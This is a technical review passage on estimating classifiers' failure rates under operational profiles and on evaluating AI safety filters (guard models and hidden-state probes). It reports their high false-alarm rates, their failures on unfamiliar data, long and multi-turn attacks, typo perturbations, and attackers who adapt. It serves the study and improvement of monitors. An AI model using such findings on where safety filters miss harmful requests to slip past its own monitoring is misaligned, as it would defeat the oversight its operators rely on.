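Because every $q_i$ and $\lambda_i$ is an estimate, the method also calculates a variance for the total, $\mathbb{V}[\lambda]$. The 97.5% upper confidence limit is $\mathbb{E}[\lambda] + 1.96\sqrt{\mathbb{V}[\lambda]}$.

The method is weakest in its treatment of empty cells. Suppose the network answers "red" for 90% of the points in an empty cell. The method estimates the cell's error rate at 10%, but if the correct answer is green, the true rate is 90%. With two classes, the estimate for an empty cell cannot exceed 50%, however badly the network does. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the method needs human labels wherever the network does worse than random guessing, but finding those regions is a large part of the problem.

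The cell size also depends on the amount of data. The smallest distance between two classes can only shrink as more points arrive, so a cell that seems small enough now may turn out to contain both classes. Zhao and colleagues recommend continuing to monitor this distance and redrawing the cells if it changes significantly.

### Results of the case studies

Zhao and colleagues applied the method to the Siemens data, two other artificial datasets and two image collections. In the equal-weight column, every cell has the same weight regardless of the profile.

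| Data | Test error | Average cell error, equal weights | Estimated pmi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens example | 1.80% | 0.30% | 0.49% |
| Artificial, sparse data | 8.00% | 0.80% | 0.83% |
| Artificial, dense data | 0.79% | 0.47% | 0.52% |
| MNIST | 2.35% | 10.66% | 3.65% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8.53% | 23.81% | 23.44% |

In the Siemens example, the profile raises the estimate from 0.30% to 0.49% because inputs are most common near the boundary between the classes, where the network makes most of its errors. In the sparse dataset, inputs are spread more evenly and the profile makes little difference.

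The estimates are hard to reconcile with the test errors. The method assumes that the data represent the operational profile. If they do, the error rate on new test data is an unbiased estimate of the pmi, so it should match the method's estimate apart from chance. But the test error is 1.5 times the estimated pmi for the dense data, 3.7 times for the Siemens example and almost ten times for the sparse data. One would expect this pattern if the estimates missed errors in empty cells, since sparse data leave more cells empty.

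The confidence limits also look too tight. For the Siemens example, Zhao and colleagues report a variance of 0.000004 and an upper limit of 0.4899%, but their formula gives 0.88% with that variance. They either listed standard deviations as variances or left out the square root. The calculation also treats the errors in the $q_i$ as independent. The smoothing width in the density estimate is 50 times the width of a cell, so an error in one cell's share will usually come with similar errors in its neighbours' shares, and the true uncertainty is probably larger.

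For images, nobody can test every cell, so the two papers limit their tests in different ways. Both first use a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses each image to a few numbers (8 for MNIST and 16 for CIFAR-10) and can rebuild an approximate image from them. They estimate the profile from the compressed images. Zhao and colleagues then divide the compressed space into cells and test the most common ones. Dong, Huang and colleagues instead sample from the compressed images, rebuild each one, and test random perturbations around it.

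| Network | Test error | Estimated pmi (Dong, Huang and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary | 2.35% | 0.047% |
| MNIST, adversarially trained | 2.12% | 0.018% |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 8.54% | 31.5% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarially trained | 16.28% | 9.7% |

The estimate for ordinary MNIST networks with the same training and test errors is 77 times lower in the second paper than in the first. It is also a fiftieth of the network's error rate on MNIST's 10,000 test images, which has a margin of error of about 0.3 percentage points. One likely reason the estimate is so low is that the rebuilt digits lack the odd strokes that make some real digits hard to read. Another is that the weights are very uneven, so a few typical digits can dominate the average.

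On CIFAR-10, the estimate for the ordinary network is far above its test error because the tests added so much noise. A limit of 0.1 lets each colour value change by about 25 of 255 levels, three times the usual RobustBench limit. The adversarially trained network makes almost twice as many errors on the test images but has less than a third of the estimated pmi. It is the better choice for a camera that produces such noise, but the ordinary network is better if the camera's pictures resemble the test images. In that case, the ordinary network's estimate of 31.5% would be far too high.

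Dong, Huang and colleagues also tried the method on robots. An underwater vehicle in a simulated water tank had to recognise six objects, including a pipe, an oil barrel and its docking cage. Adversarial training reduced the detector's estimated pmi. But on a wheeled robot that recognised traffic signs, adversarial training cut the detector's mean average precision (a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1) from 0.99 to 0.80 on test images, and to 0.52 for one-way signs. The researchers concluded that such a large loss of ordinary accuracy can outweigh the gain in robustness and make a system less reliable.

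The method has worked best on a problem with few inputs. CORONET, a tool that helps doctors decide whether to admit cancer patients with COVID-19, uses a decision tree with 11 inputs. For this model, the estimated pmi matched the result of 100,000 plain random tests. The match supports the calculation but does not test the assumption that patients' data vary as the random disturbances do.

### High dimensions, changing profiles and attackers

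The number of cells grows exponentially with the number of values in an input. With a perturbation limit of 0.1 in each direction, five cells cover the range of one colour value. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 such values, so covering all possible images would take $5^{3072}$ cells, a number with more than 2,000 digits.

Dong, Huang and colleagues point out that when cells are this small, only a small fraction correspond to physically plausible images. As a compromise, Zhao and colleagues suggest testing the most common cells until they cover, for example, 99% of the profile, and assuming the classifier always fails in the rest. This keeps the estimate cautious but adds one percentage point to the pmi. Supporting a claim of fewer than 1 failure in 10,000 would require testing cells that cover more than 99.99% of the profile.

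Dong, Huang and colleagues avoid this penalty by testing a random sample of neighbourhoods. This is slow but feasible. At 6.7 seconds each, the 25,000 neighbourhoods in their CIFAR-10 estimate would take about 47 hours to test one after another. However, local tests cannot replace the 30,000 independent inputs in the earlier calculation, because a million perturbed copies of 1,000 photographs still show only 1,000 scenes. Testing these copies can show how the classifier handles noise in those scenes, but not how it handles kinds of scene missing from the sample.

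Another objection is that the profile may be unknown or change. Developers often collect equal numbers of images from each class so that the classifier learns all of them. CIFAR-10, for example, has 6,000 images per class, which is unlikely to match any real use. Dong, Huang and colleagues reply that estimating a profile requires only unlabelled inputs, which are easy to collect. Developers can start with data from similar products, adjust the weights with expert advice, and update the profile while the system runs. They can also add a program that detects sudden changes.

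With the weighted sum, the evaluator only has to change two weights when the share of night images rises from 5% to 40%, which raises the result from 1.95% to 8.6%. But there may be few tests of the inputs that have become more common. Suppose a classifier has passed 30,000 tests without a failure, 1,500 of them at night. With 5% of inputs at night, these results limit the pmi to 1 in 10,000. With 40% at night, they limit it only to 8 in 10,000, because the failure rate at night could be as high as 1 in 500.

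An attacker creates a harder problem, since the inputs then depend on the classifier's weaknesses. If a share $a$ of inputs comes from attackers and the rest follow the ordinary profile, the failure rate is

$$(1-a)\,\lambda + a\,\big(1-\mathrm{RA}(\varepsilon)\big)$$

Suppose a classifier fails on 1 in 10,000 ordinary inputs and has a robust accuracy of 50%. If 1% of inputs are attacks, the overall failure rate is 0.51%, and almost all the failures are successful attacks. The formula is useful for exploring scenarios, but nobody can estimate $a$ from past data with much confidence, because attackers who find a weakness will use it again and tell others. Where attacks are a serious possibility, a pmi needs to be reported with a separate worst-case result. Dong, Huang and colleagues leave security out of their detailed argument.

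### From a failure rate to a safety argument

A pmi alone does not show whether a system is safe, because the same error can be harmless in one system and fatal in another. Engineers make that judgement in a safety case, which uses evidence to argue that a system is safe enough for a particular use. UK nuclear regulation requires one. Dong, Huang and colleagues show how to use a classifier's failure rate in a safety case, with the example of an underwater vehicle that inspects pipelines and cables.

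The argument begins with a list of what must not happen, such as coming too close to a pipeline. A team of experts then checks, for each part of the system, what would happen if a signal were late, missing or wrong. They find that misclassifying an object can give the path planner a wrong value, which can lead to erratic navigation and a collision. They also list countermeasures, including guidance by sound and keeping a larger distance when the classification is uncertain.

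Next, a fault tree connects the failures of individual parts to the accident, so that engineers can calculate the probability of the accident or work backwards from a target to how reliable each part must be. Suppose the vehicle is allowed to come too close to at most 1 in 100,000 objects, and this happens only if the classifier is wrong and the acoustic guidance also fails. If the guidance fails 1 time in 100, the classifier can fail up to 1 time in 1,000. About 3,000 failure-free tests would then be enough, compared with 300,000 if the classifier had to meet the target alone. This calculation assumes that the two parts fail independently. If both tend to fail near the same objects, the classifier must fail less often than 1 time in 1,000.

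The overall target comes from outside the calculation. Under British regulation, risks often have to be as low as reasonably practicable. French railway law requires a new system to be at least as safe as comparable existing ones, and US medical devices may have to be substantially equivalent to a device already on the market. For the underwater vehicle, Dong, Huang and colleagues suggest matching human divers or the operators of remotely controlled vehicles. They found too little data on how often those people make mistakes and urge the industry to collect more.

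The format turns every assumption behind the pmi into a claim that needs its own support, including the assumptions that the data represent the profile and that each cell has one correct label. This helps reviewers, who can reject one of these claims without disputing the final number. The argument for the vehicle is incomplete because it covers the classification of objects but not whether the detector locates them correctly, notices them in time and keeps track of them.

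### What the law, standards and audit proposals ask for

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. The summary on the European Commission's *Article 15* page adds that the instructions for use must state the system's accuracy and the metrics used to measure it. Security measures should address adversarial examples, among other attacks.

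The article sets no minimum accuracy, perturbation budget or failure rate. The European Commission's *Recital 74* page links the appropriate level to the system's intended purpose and the state of the art. A pmi for a stated profile reflects the intended purpose better than robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, but it does not cover adversarial examples, so a developer would probably need both kinds of evidence.

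These requirements do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* of 8 July 2026 amended the AI Act and postponed them. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, the rules for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III apply from 2 December 2027. These uses include employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. The rules for AI in regulated products under Annex I apply from 2 August 2028.

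One reason for the delay is that the technical standards are late. A system that conforms to a harmonised standard, one the EU has requested and published for this purpose, is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirements. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026, they had published only the quality management standard for high-risk systems, and the others were still in development. The Act also requires the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods, so how to measure an appropriate level remains an open question.

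ISO/IEC TR 24029-1 (2021) gives an overview of statistical, formal and empirical ways to assess the robustness of neural networks. ISO/IEC 24029-2 (2023) describes how to use formal methods, which can prove, for example, that a network gives the same answer throughout a range of inputs. Both leave users to decide what result is acceptable. For ordinary accuracy, aai-institute's *Accuracy, Robustness and Cybersecurity* recommends ISO/IEC TS 4213 as an overview of measures for classifiers.

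Audit proposals focus on what a robustness claim must specify. In *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing*, Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues (2026) derived 43 requirements from 74 studies and asked 128 researchers and practitioners to rate them. About 81% of the ratings indicated agreement. The respondents' comments led to one more requirement, on outside suppliers of models, data and software.

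Several of the requirements correspond to parts of a pmi estimate. An audit should state the system's intended use and operating conditions, the disturbances and failures it covers, and any justified exclusions. Its test data should cover the relevant groups of people, unusual cases and operating conditions. Developers should monitor the system after release, and auditors should reassess it when the data, users, attacks, model or conditions change. For the camera in the earlier example, the claim might be that it misclassifies fewer than 2.5% of images, with 95% confidence, as long as no more than 5% of them are taken at night. If the share of night images rose, auditors would reassess the system.

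The high level of agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Only 8% of the 1,720 people invited responded, and those who already care about robustness audits were probably more likely to do so. Respondents could also easily agree that test data should be sufficient, because the requirement does not say how much is enough. Owotogbe and colleagues have not yet tested whether audits that follow their list find more failures than other audits.

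## Do these findings hold for text classifiers and AI safety filters?

Researchers developed most of these measures for image classifiers with a fixed list of classes. An AI safety filter is also a classifier, usually with two classes. It reads a user's request or a language model's response and either flags it as harmful or lets it through. Some filters are guard models, which are language models trained for this task. Others are probes, which are small classifiers that read a language model's hidden states (the numbers the model computes while processing text).

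Recent studies have found many of the same problems in these filters, including large drops in performance on unfamiliar data, overconfidence, and hidden groups with high error rates. The operational profile matters even more for these filters than for most image classifiers, because harmful requests are usually rare.

### How often is an alarm right?

Suppose a filter catches 95% of harmful requests and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. If 1 request in 1,000 is harmful, then 100,000 requests include 100 harmful ones, and the filter catches 95 of them. It also flags 999 of the 99,900 harmless requests, so only 95 of its 1,094 alarms are right, or about 9%. This share is the filter's precision. If a share $\pi$ of requests is harmful, and the filter flags a fraction $t$ of the harmful requests and a fraction $f$ of the harmless ones, then

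$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi t}{\pi t + (1-\pi) f}$$

| Harmful requests | Right alarms per 100,000 requests | False alarms per 100,000 requests | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 47,500 | 500 | 99% |
| 1 in 10 | 9,500 | 900 | 91% |
| 1 in 100 | 950 | 990 | 49% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 95 | 999 | 9% |

Every row describes the same filter with the same AUROC, since AUROC does not depend on how many requests of each kind arrive. In the last row, catching every harmful request would raise precision only from 8.7% to 9.1%, but cutting the false-alarm rate from 1% to 0.1% would raise it to 49%.

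A precision of 9% may be acceptable if an alarm only triggers a second check, but not if it closes someone's account. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) recommends reporting precision for a range of plausible base rates, because developers rarely know the true rate. *SITO* (2026), a test of a commercial text filter in English, Ukrainian and a mixture of Ukrainian and Russian, reports it for base rates of 1%, 5% and 10%.

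The proportion of harmful texts can also change which filter looks best. *Baszta* (2026), a study of Polish safety filters, discusses earlier results on real user traffic, where only a few percent of inputs were harmful. Of the texts flagged by a filter called Bielik Guard, 77.7% were harmful, compared with 31.6% and 11.4% for two competitors. But *Baszta*'s own test sets are 43.7% and 100% harmful, which favours filters that flag a lot, and a filter that flagged everything would get a perfect score on the second set.

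F1 can also hide large differences between filters. *Iris Content Guard* (2026) compares its filter with a DeepSeek model that had almost the same F1 on requests (88.8% against 88.5%). When each threshold was set to flag at most 5% of harmless requests, the Iris filter caught 78.6% of the harmful ones and the DeepSeek model caught 46.6%. Even a 5% limit is loose, because if 1 request in 1,000 were harmful, fewer than 2% of the Iris filter's alarms would be correct.

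AUROC can also hide a large loss at a strict threshold. In *Latent Undertow*, David, Fomin and LeVi (2026) added about three ordinary typing errors to each message. A probe's AUROC fell only from 0.998 to 0.993, but at a false-alarm rate of 1%, the share of malicious messages it caught fell from 97.4% to 85.4%. One alternative is logAUC, which *How Useful Is Cross-Domain Generalization for Training LLM Monitors?* (2026) uses for strong classifiers. It covers only false-alarm rates between 0.1% and 10%, on a logarithmic scale, so the range from 0.1% to 1% counts as much as the range from 1% to 10%.

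### Do filters work on unfamiliar data?

*Death by a Thousand Directions* (Shah, Angeline and colleagues, 2025) trained a separate probe for each of 55 kinds of harm, such as employment scams, using ten harmful and ten harmless prompts per probe. On the language model Llama-3.1-8B, average accuracy was 0.90 on held-out data from the same source and 0.65 on new data, which consisted of 100 harmful requests from the HarmBench collection and 100 school maths problems.

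The result also depended on the language model. Probes on Llama's middle layers flagged most of the HarmBench requests as harmful. Probes on Qwen2-7B labelled far more of them safe, even though the researchers used the highest of the 55 probe scores, which should make flagging more likely. The maths problems are an easy test of false alarms because they hardly resemble harmful requests.

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) found even larger drops in *False Sense of Security*. Their probes were over 98% accurate on familiar data, but a Gemma-3-27B probe trained on the ForbiddenQuestions set and harmless instructions from Alpaca recognised none of HarmBench's harmful requests. One likely reason is that HarmBench's requests are mostly phrased as instructions, like the harmless half of the training data. A lower threshold might have caught some of them, because accuracy on an all-harmful set doesn't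 show how well the probe's scores separate harmful requests from harmless ones.

Two further experiments support the idea that these probes had learned phrasing. A simple classifier that only counted words and short phrases was usually more than 95% accurate on the familiar data. Wang and colleagues also replaced the harmful content of requests while keeping their form, turning a request to make a bomb into one to make bread. The probes correctly labelled only 8% to 37% of the edited requests as harmless. When they also rephrased the requests, accuracy rose to 83% to 100% in the cases they tested.

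*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) measured the problem on a larger scale, with 18 datasets and 105,000 prompts. Ordinary cross-validation draws training and test prompts from the same datasets. Fomin instead held out one dataset at a time, trained on the others and tested on the held-out one.

| Language model | AUROC, same datasets | AUROC, dataset left out |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
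| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

The familiar scores are almost identical, so they don't help predict which probe will be most reliable. Results differ even more on individual datasets. In one collection of attacks on AI agents, the probe detected 98.9% of attacks with Llama and 0% with the smallest Qwen model. With Llama, it also wrongly flagged 0.4% of the harmless prompts in one instruction dataset and 17.4% of the harmless emails in another dataset.

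Eleven of the datasets contain only harmful or only harmless prompts, so a probe can predict the label by recognising the dataset. A separate classifier identified a prompt's dataset 96.6% of the time. Shortcuts are therefore a plausible explanation for the gap, but removing 14 suspected shortcut features hardly changed AUROC, and Fomin does not claim that shortcuts are the cause. As on DomainBed, methods designed for unfamiliar domains helped little. The seven Fomin tried changed accuracy by between −1.75 and +0.7 percentage points.

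A later study, *Prompted to Discriminate* (David and Fomin, 2026), had slightly more success. It added a short instruction after the user's message, asking the language model to classify the message, and applied the probe at that instruction. This raised AUROC on left-out datasets by up to about four points. Asking for the meaningless labels "A" and "B" worked about as well as asking for "malicious" and "benign", so the gain does not show that the probe had learned what harm is.

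Other text classifiers have similar difficulties. OODSelect found a large subset of CivilComments on which otherwise better toxicity classifiers did worse. *DACTYL* (2025) reports that detectors of AI-written text trained on one domain may not generalise even to other texts in that domain.

### Harmful requests with harmless twins

New datasets usually differ in both topic and style, which makes it hard to isolate the cause of a failure. *The Entanglement Wall* (Schwarz, 2026) therefore uses pairs of requests written with the help of language models. The two requests in each pair have the same topic and similar wording, but one asks for something harmful and the other for legitimate work, such as analysing malicious software during an authorised investigation.

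Schwarz trained probes on five language models using ordinary harmful and harmless requests, and chose thresholds that caught about 95% of the harmful ones. AUROC was 0.996 to 0.999 on a broad test, but only 0.701 to 0.860 on the main set of 70 pairs, each made up of a harmful request and a similar harmless one. On these pairs, the original thresholds still caught at least 94% of the harmful requests, but they also blocked 69% to 99% of the harmless ones.

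Within a pair, the harmful request still scored higher 83% to 93% of the time. But correct order within pairs doesn't guarantee that one threshold can separate harmful requests from harmless ones. Suppose two harmful requests score 5 and 9, and their harmless twins score 4 and 8. Any threshold low enough to catch the harmful request that scored 5 also blocks the harmless one that scored 8. New thresholds chosen on the pairs themselves still left an average error rate of 23% to 33%.

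The hidden states seem to contain the missing information, because probes trained on labelled pairs could separate them on the three models Schwarz tested. The original probe failed because its training data didn't require it to learn this distinction, just as the network never had to tell dogs from cats.

Schwarz's probes rarely blocked the prompts in XSTest, a set of harmless requests with alarming words, such as one about killing a computer process. Wang and colleagues found false-alarm rates of 40% to 80% on the same set. The two studies built and trained their probes differently, so one study's XSTest result is weak evidence about probes in general.

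### Which groups of texts have high error rates?

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) gives an unusually detailed breakdown of errors in detecting requests for help with cyberattacks. The table compares the error rates, in percent, of two probes trained only on short inputs, a third trained on both short and long inputs, and Google's language model Gemini 2.5 Flash, which was prompted to classify the requests. The attention probe learns which parts of the text to weight most.

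| Test inputs | Linear probe | Attention probe | Attention probe, long training | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary short requests (false alarms) | 1.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Harmless security requests (false alarms) | 11.4 | 10.1 | 7.0 | 14.1 |
| Short attacks (misses) | 13.7 | 10.0 | 9.4 | 8.6 |
| Long attacks (misses) | 99.1 | 87.9 | 1.3 | 6.1 |
| Attacks over several turns (misses) | 63.3 | 35.9 | 29.3 | 13.5 |
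| Weighted error over all nine test sets | 6.2 | 3.5 | 2.4 | 2.0 |

The linear probe misses nearly all long attacks, yet its weighted error is only 6.2%. The weights count a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a miss, because attacks are rare. This weighting is sensible for choosing a threshold, but the resulting average does not show how badly the probe does on long attacks. No method was best on every set.

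Kramár and colleagues also combined a probe with a language model that classified only the requests the probe was unsure about. Sending about 8% of requests to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower error than either classifier alone, although the uncertainty in this result was large. This is selective classification with a second classifier in place of a human checker.

Errors also differ by dialect and by the people a text mentions. *Why Policy Prompts Are Not Enough* (2026) reviews earlier studies in which toxicity classifiers often mistook African American English for hate speech and wrongly flagged harmless uses of words such as "gay" and "Muslim". The pattern persists in newer systems. *Not Safe for All* (2026) tested image-generator safeguards in five English dialects. One safeguard, PromptGuard, blocked 43.6% of harmless prompts in African American English, 23.4 percentage points more than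 in standard American English. Another safeguard in the study, SLD, blocked under 1%, so high block rates for the dialect are not inevitable.

Results in English can also be a poor guide to other languages. In *UbuntuGuard* (2026), a benchmark for African languages, guard models from every family scored highest on the English version.

In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) ran three guard models on web sentences that at least one older filter had flagged. Llama Guard flagged 38.1% of those mentioning transgender people and 21.5% of those mentioning cisgender people. It also flagged 95.9% of sentences mentioning Central Americans, compared with 26.2% for other regions. But a list of sexual words flagged 99.3% of the same sentences, so their sexual content may explain much of the regional gap. Changing only the group named in a sentence, as in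 a CheckList test, would separate the effect of the group name from that of the surrounding content.

### Is a filter's confidence useful?

Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, tested nine guard models on 12 datasets and found that they tended to be overconfident. The lowest average calibration error was 14.4% for requests and 11.4% for responses. WildGuard had the lowest average for requests, but its error ranged from 4.4% to 33.8% across datasets.

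Calibration also varied with the language model that wrote the response. Llama Guard 2 had a calibration error of 5.8% on responses from one model and 39.4% on responses from another. Part of this spread may be due to chance, because each model supplied only a fraction of the responses and small samples inflate calibration error.

*Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) compared general-purpose language models and guard models on about 1,400 items, half of them harmful, from seven benchmarks. The table shows four of the general-purpose models.

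| Model | Accuracy | False alarms | Misses | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 86.4% | 18.6% | 8.7% | 0.126 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 82.7% | 27.2% | 7.5% | 0.168 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 67.8% | 9.8% | 54.1% | 0.127 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 53.6% | 84.8% | 7.7% | 0.368 |

OLMo is about as well calibrated as Qwen but misses more than half of the harmful items. Its confidence is also less useful for finding errors. When a human reviewed the least confident half of the items, the error rate on the rest was 24.7% for OLMo and 4.4% for Qwen. The four guard models in the study raised fewer false alarms than the average general-purpose model, but one, ShieldGemma, missed 50.2% of harmful items, partly because its policy covers only four types of harm.

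Temperature scaling reduced the general-purpose models' calibration error by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0. But Hu fitted and tested it on items from the same benchmarks, and half of those items were harmful. Confidence calibrated on that mix is wrong for ordinary traffic, where harmful items are much rarer. Suppose a filter correctly gives an item a 90% chance of being harmful when half of all items are harmful. If only 1 in 1,000 were harmful and nothing else changed, that item's chance of being harmful would be 0.9%.

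Hu also calculated which model would cost least if a miss is $\lambda$ times as costly as a false alarm:

$$R = (1-\pi)\,\mathrm{FA} + \pi\lambda\,\mathrm{Miss}$$

FA and Miss in the table are the false-alarm and miss rates. Hu concludes that OLMo is the best choice when harmful content is rare, but wherever OLMo has a lower $R$ than Qwen on these figures, using no filter gives an even lower $R$. For example, with 5% harmful content and both errors weighted equally, $R$ is 0.18 for Qwen, 0.12 for OLMo and 0.05 for no filter. False-alarm rates would probably be lower on ordinary traffic, because some of the benchmarks contain deliberately difficult harmless items. The comparison still shows why a filter's evaluation should include the option of flagging nothing.

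### Vision-language models as classifiers

A general-purpose vision-language model can act as a classifier when given an image and a list of possible answers. In *VLM-RobustBench*, Saxena, Suglia and Minervini (2026) tested 11 such models on multiple-choice questions about images damaged in 133 ways, which differed in kind or strength. Their main results cover nine of the models.

On MMBench, where most questions depend on the image, accuracy on undamaged images was between 85% and 91%. Most mild damage reduced accuracy by at most one percentage point, but the worst setting lowered it by 26 to 34 points, depending on the model. Larger models were not consistently more robust. How bad an image looks to people was also a poor predictor of lost accuracy. Severe darkening reduced accuracy by an average of 1.6 points, whereas mild frosted-glass blur reduced it by 8.1 points. ResNet-50 showed the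 same pattern on ImageNet-C.

A model's accuracy may drop only slightly when an image is damaged because the model gained little from the image in the first place. Saxena and colleagues also asked the questions without any image. On MMMU-Pro, a set of harder questions, Qwen3-VL-4B answered 31.5% correctly with the image and 24.4% without it. The image added only 7.1 points, and the worst damage removed 7.4. Dividing each drop by the points the image adds accounts for this, but the ratio becomes unstable when the image adds little.

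Sui, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models*, tested 13 models and found that mild corruption sometimes raised accuracy while making the probabilities of the possible answers less trustworthy. They had selected images on which corruption changed the models' predictions, so wrong answers became right by accident more often than they would in ordinary use. Their result still supports recording what happens to each image, as in the paired evaluations of Wei and colleagues.

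### What differs from images

People disagree about whether a text is harmful much more often than about whether a photograph shows a cat. Stranisci and colleagues asked two students whether they would remove each of 500 sentences. The students agreed on 85% of them, but their kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.46. They would have kept 91.3% of the content that guard models flagged, though this percentage doesn't apply to all flagged text because the researchers deliberately included many sentences on which the automatic systems disagreed. The guard models also disagreed with one another, with kappas between 0.30 and 0.60.

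Some of this disagreement comes from different rules. For example, Llama Guard covers privacy and intellectual property, so a benchmark without those categories will count its flags in those areas as errors. Hu had two language models relabel 150 items under each benchmark's own policy, and their labels agreed closely with the originals (kappas of 0.89 and 0.87). A filter's error rate is therefore meaningful only alongside the policy that defines an error.

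Even a clear policy may not determine the correct label. Schwarz points out that whether a request is harmful can depend on the person's intention and authorisation, which the text may not reveal. If an authorised investigator and a criminal send the same request, a filter that uses only the text must give both the same label, and one will be wrong.

Text also has no natural equivalent of the perturbation budget. A picture of a cat still shows a cat after a change of eight brightness levels, but replacing one word can make a harmful request harmless, and a complete rewrite can keep its meaning. Kumar and Mishra (2025), in *Robustness in Large Language Models*, list typing errors, paraphrases and changes of sentence structure among the variations that a robust model should tolerate. No single distance covers all of these, so a person or a model has to judge whether the meaning stayed the same.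 In the typing-error study, a language model judged that the meaning was unchanged in 94.6% of pairs. A robustness score for text therefore depends partly on how accurate such judgments are.

Fixed test sets don't capture how people adapt to a filter. Fomin notes that testing on a dataset left out of training measures performance on a fixed new source, not against someone trying to get past the filter. Kramár and colleagues report that their improvements did not substantially reduce the success of attackers who adapt. Fixed tests therefore probably underestimate miss rates wherever users have a reason to avoid detection.

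Monitoring after release can reveal some shifts in the data a classifier receives. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) tested a monitoring method on four safety classifiers. The method detected 91.5% of shifts and raised a false alarm in 5.6% of the comparison streams without a shift. But such a monitor could miss a change in behaviour by a few users, because they may hardly alter the stream as a whole.
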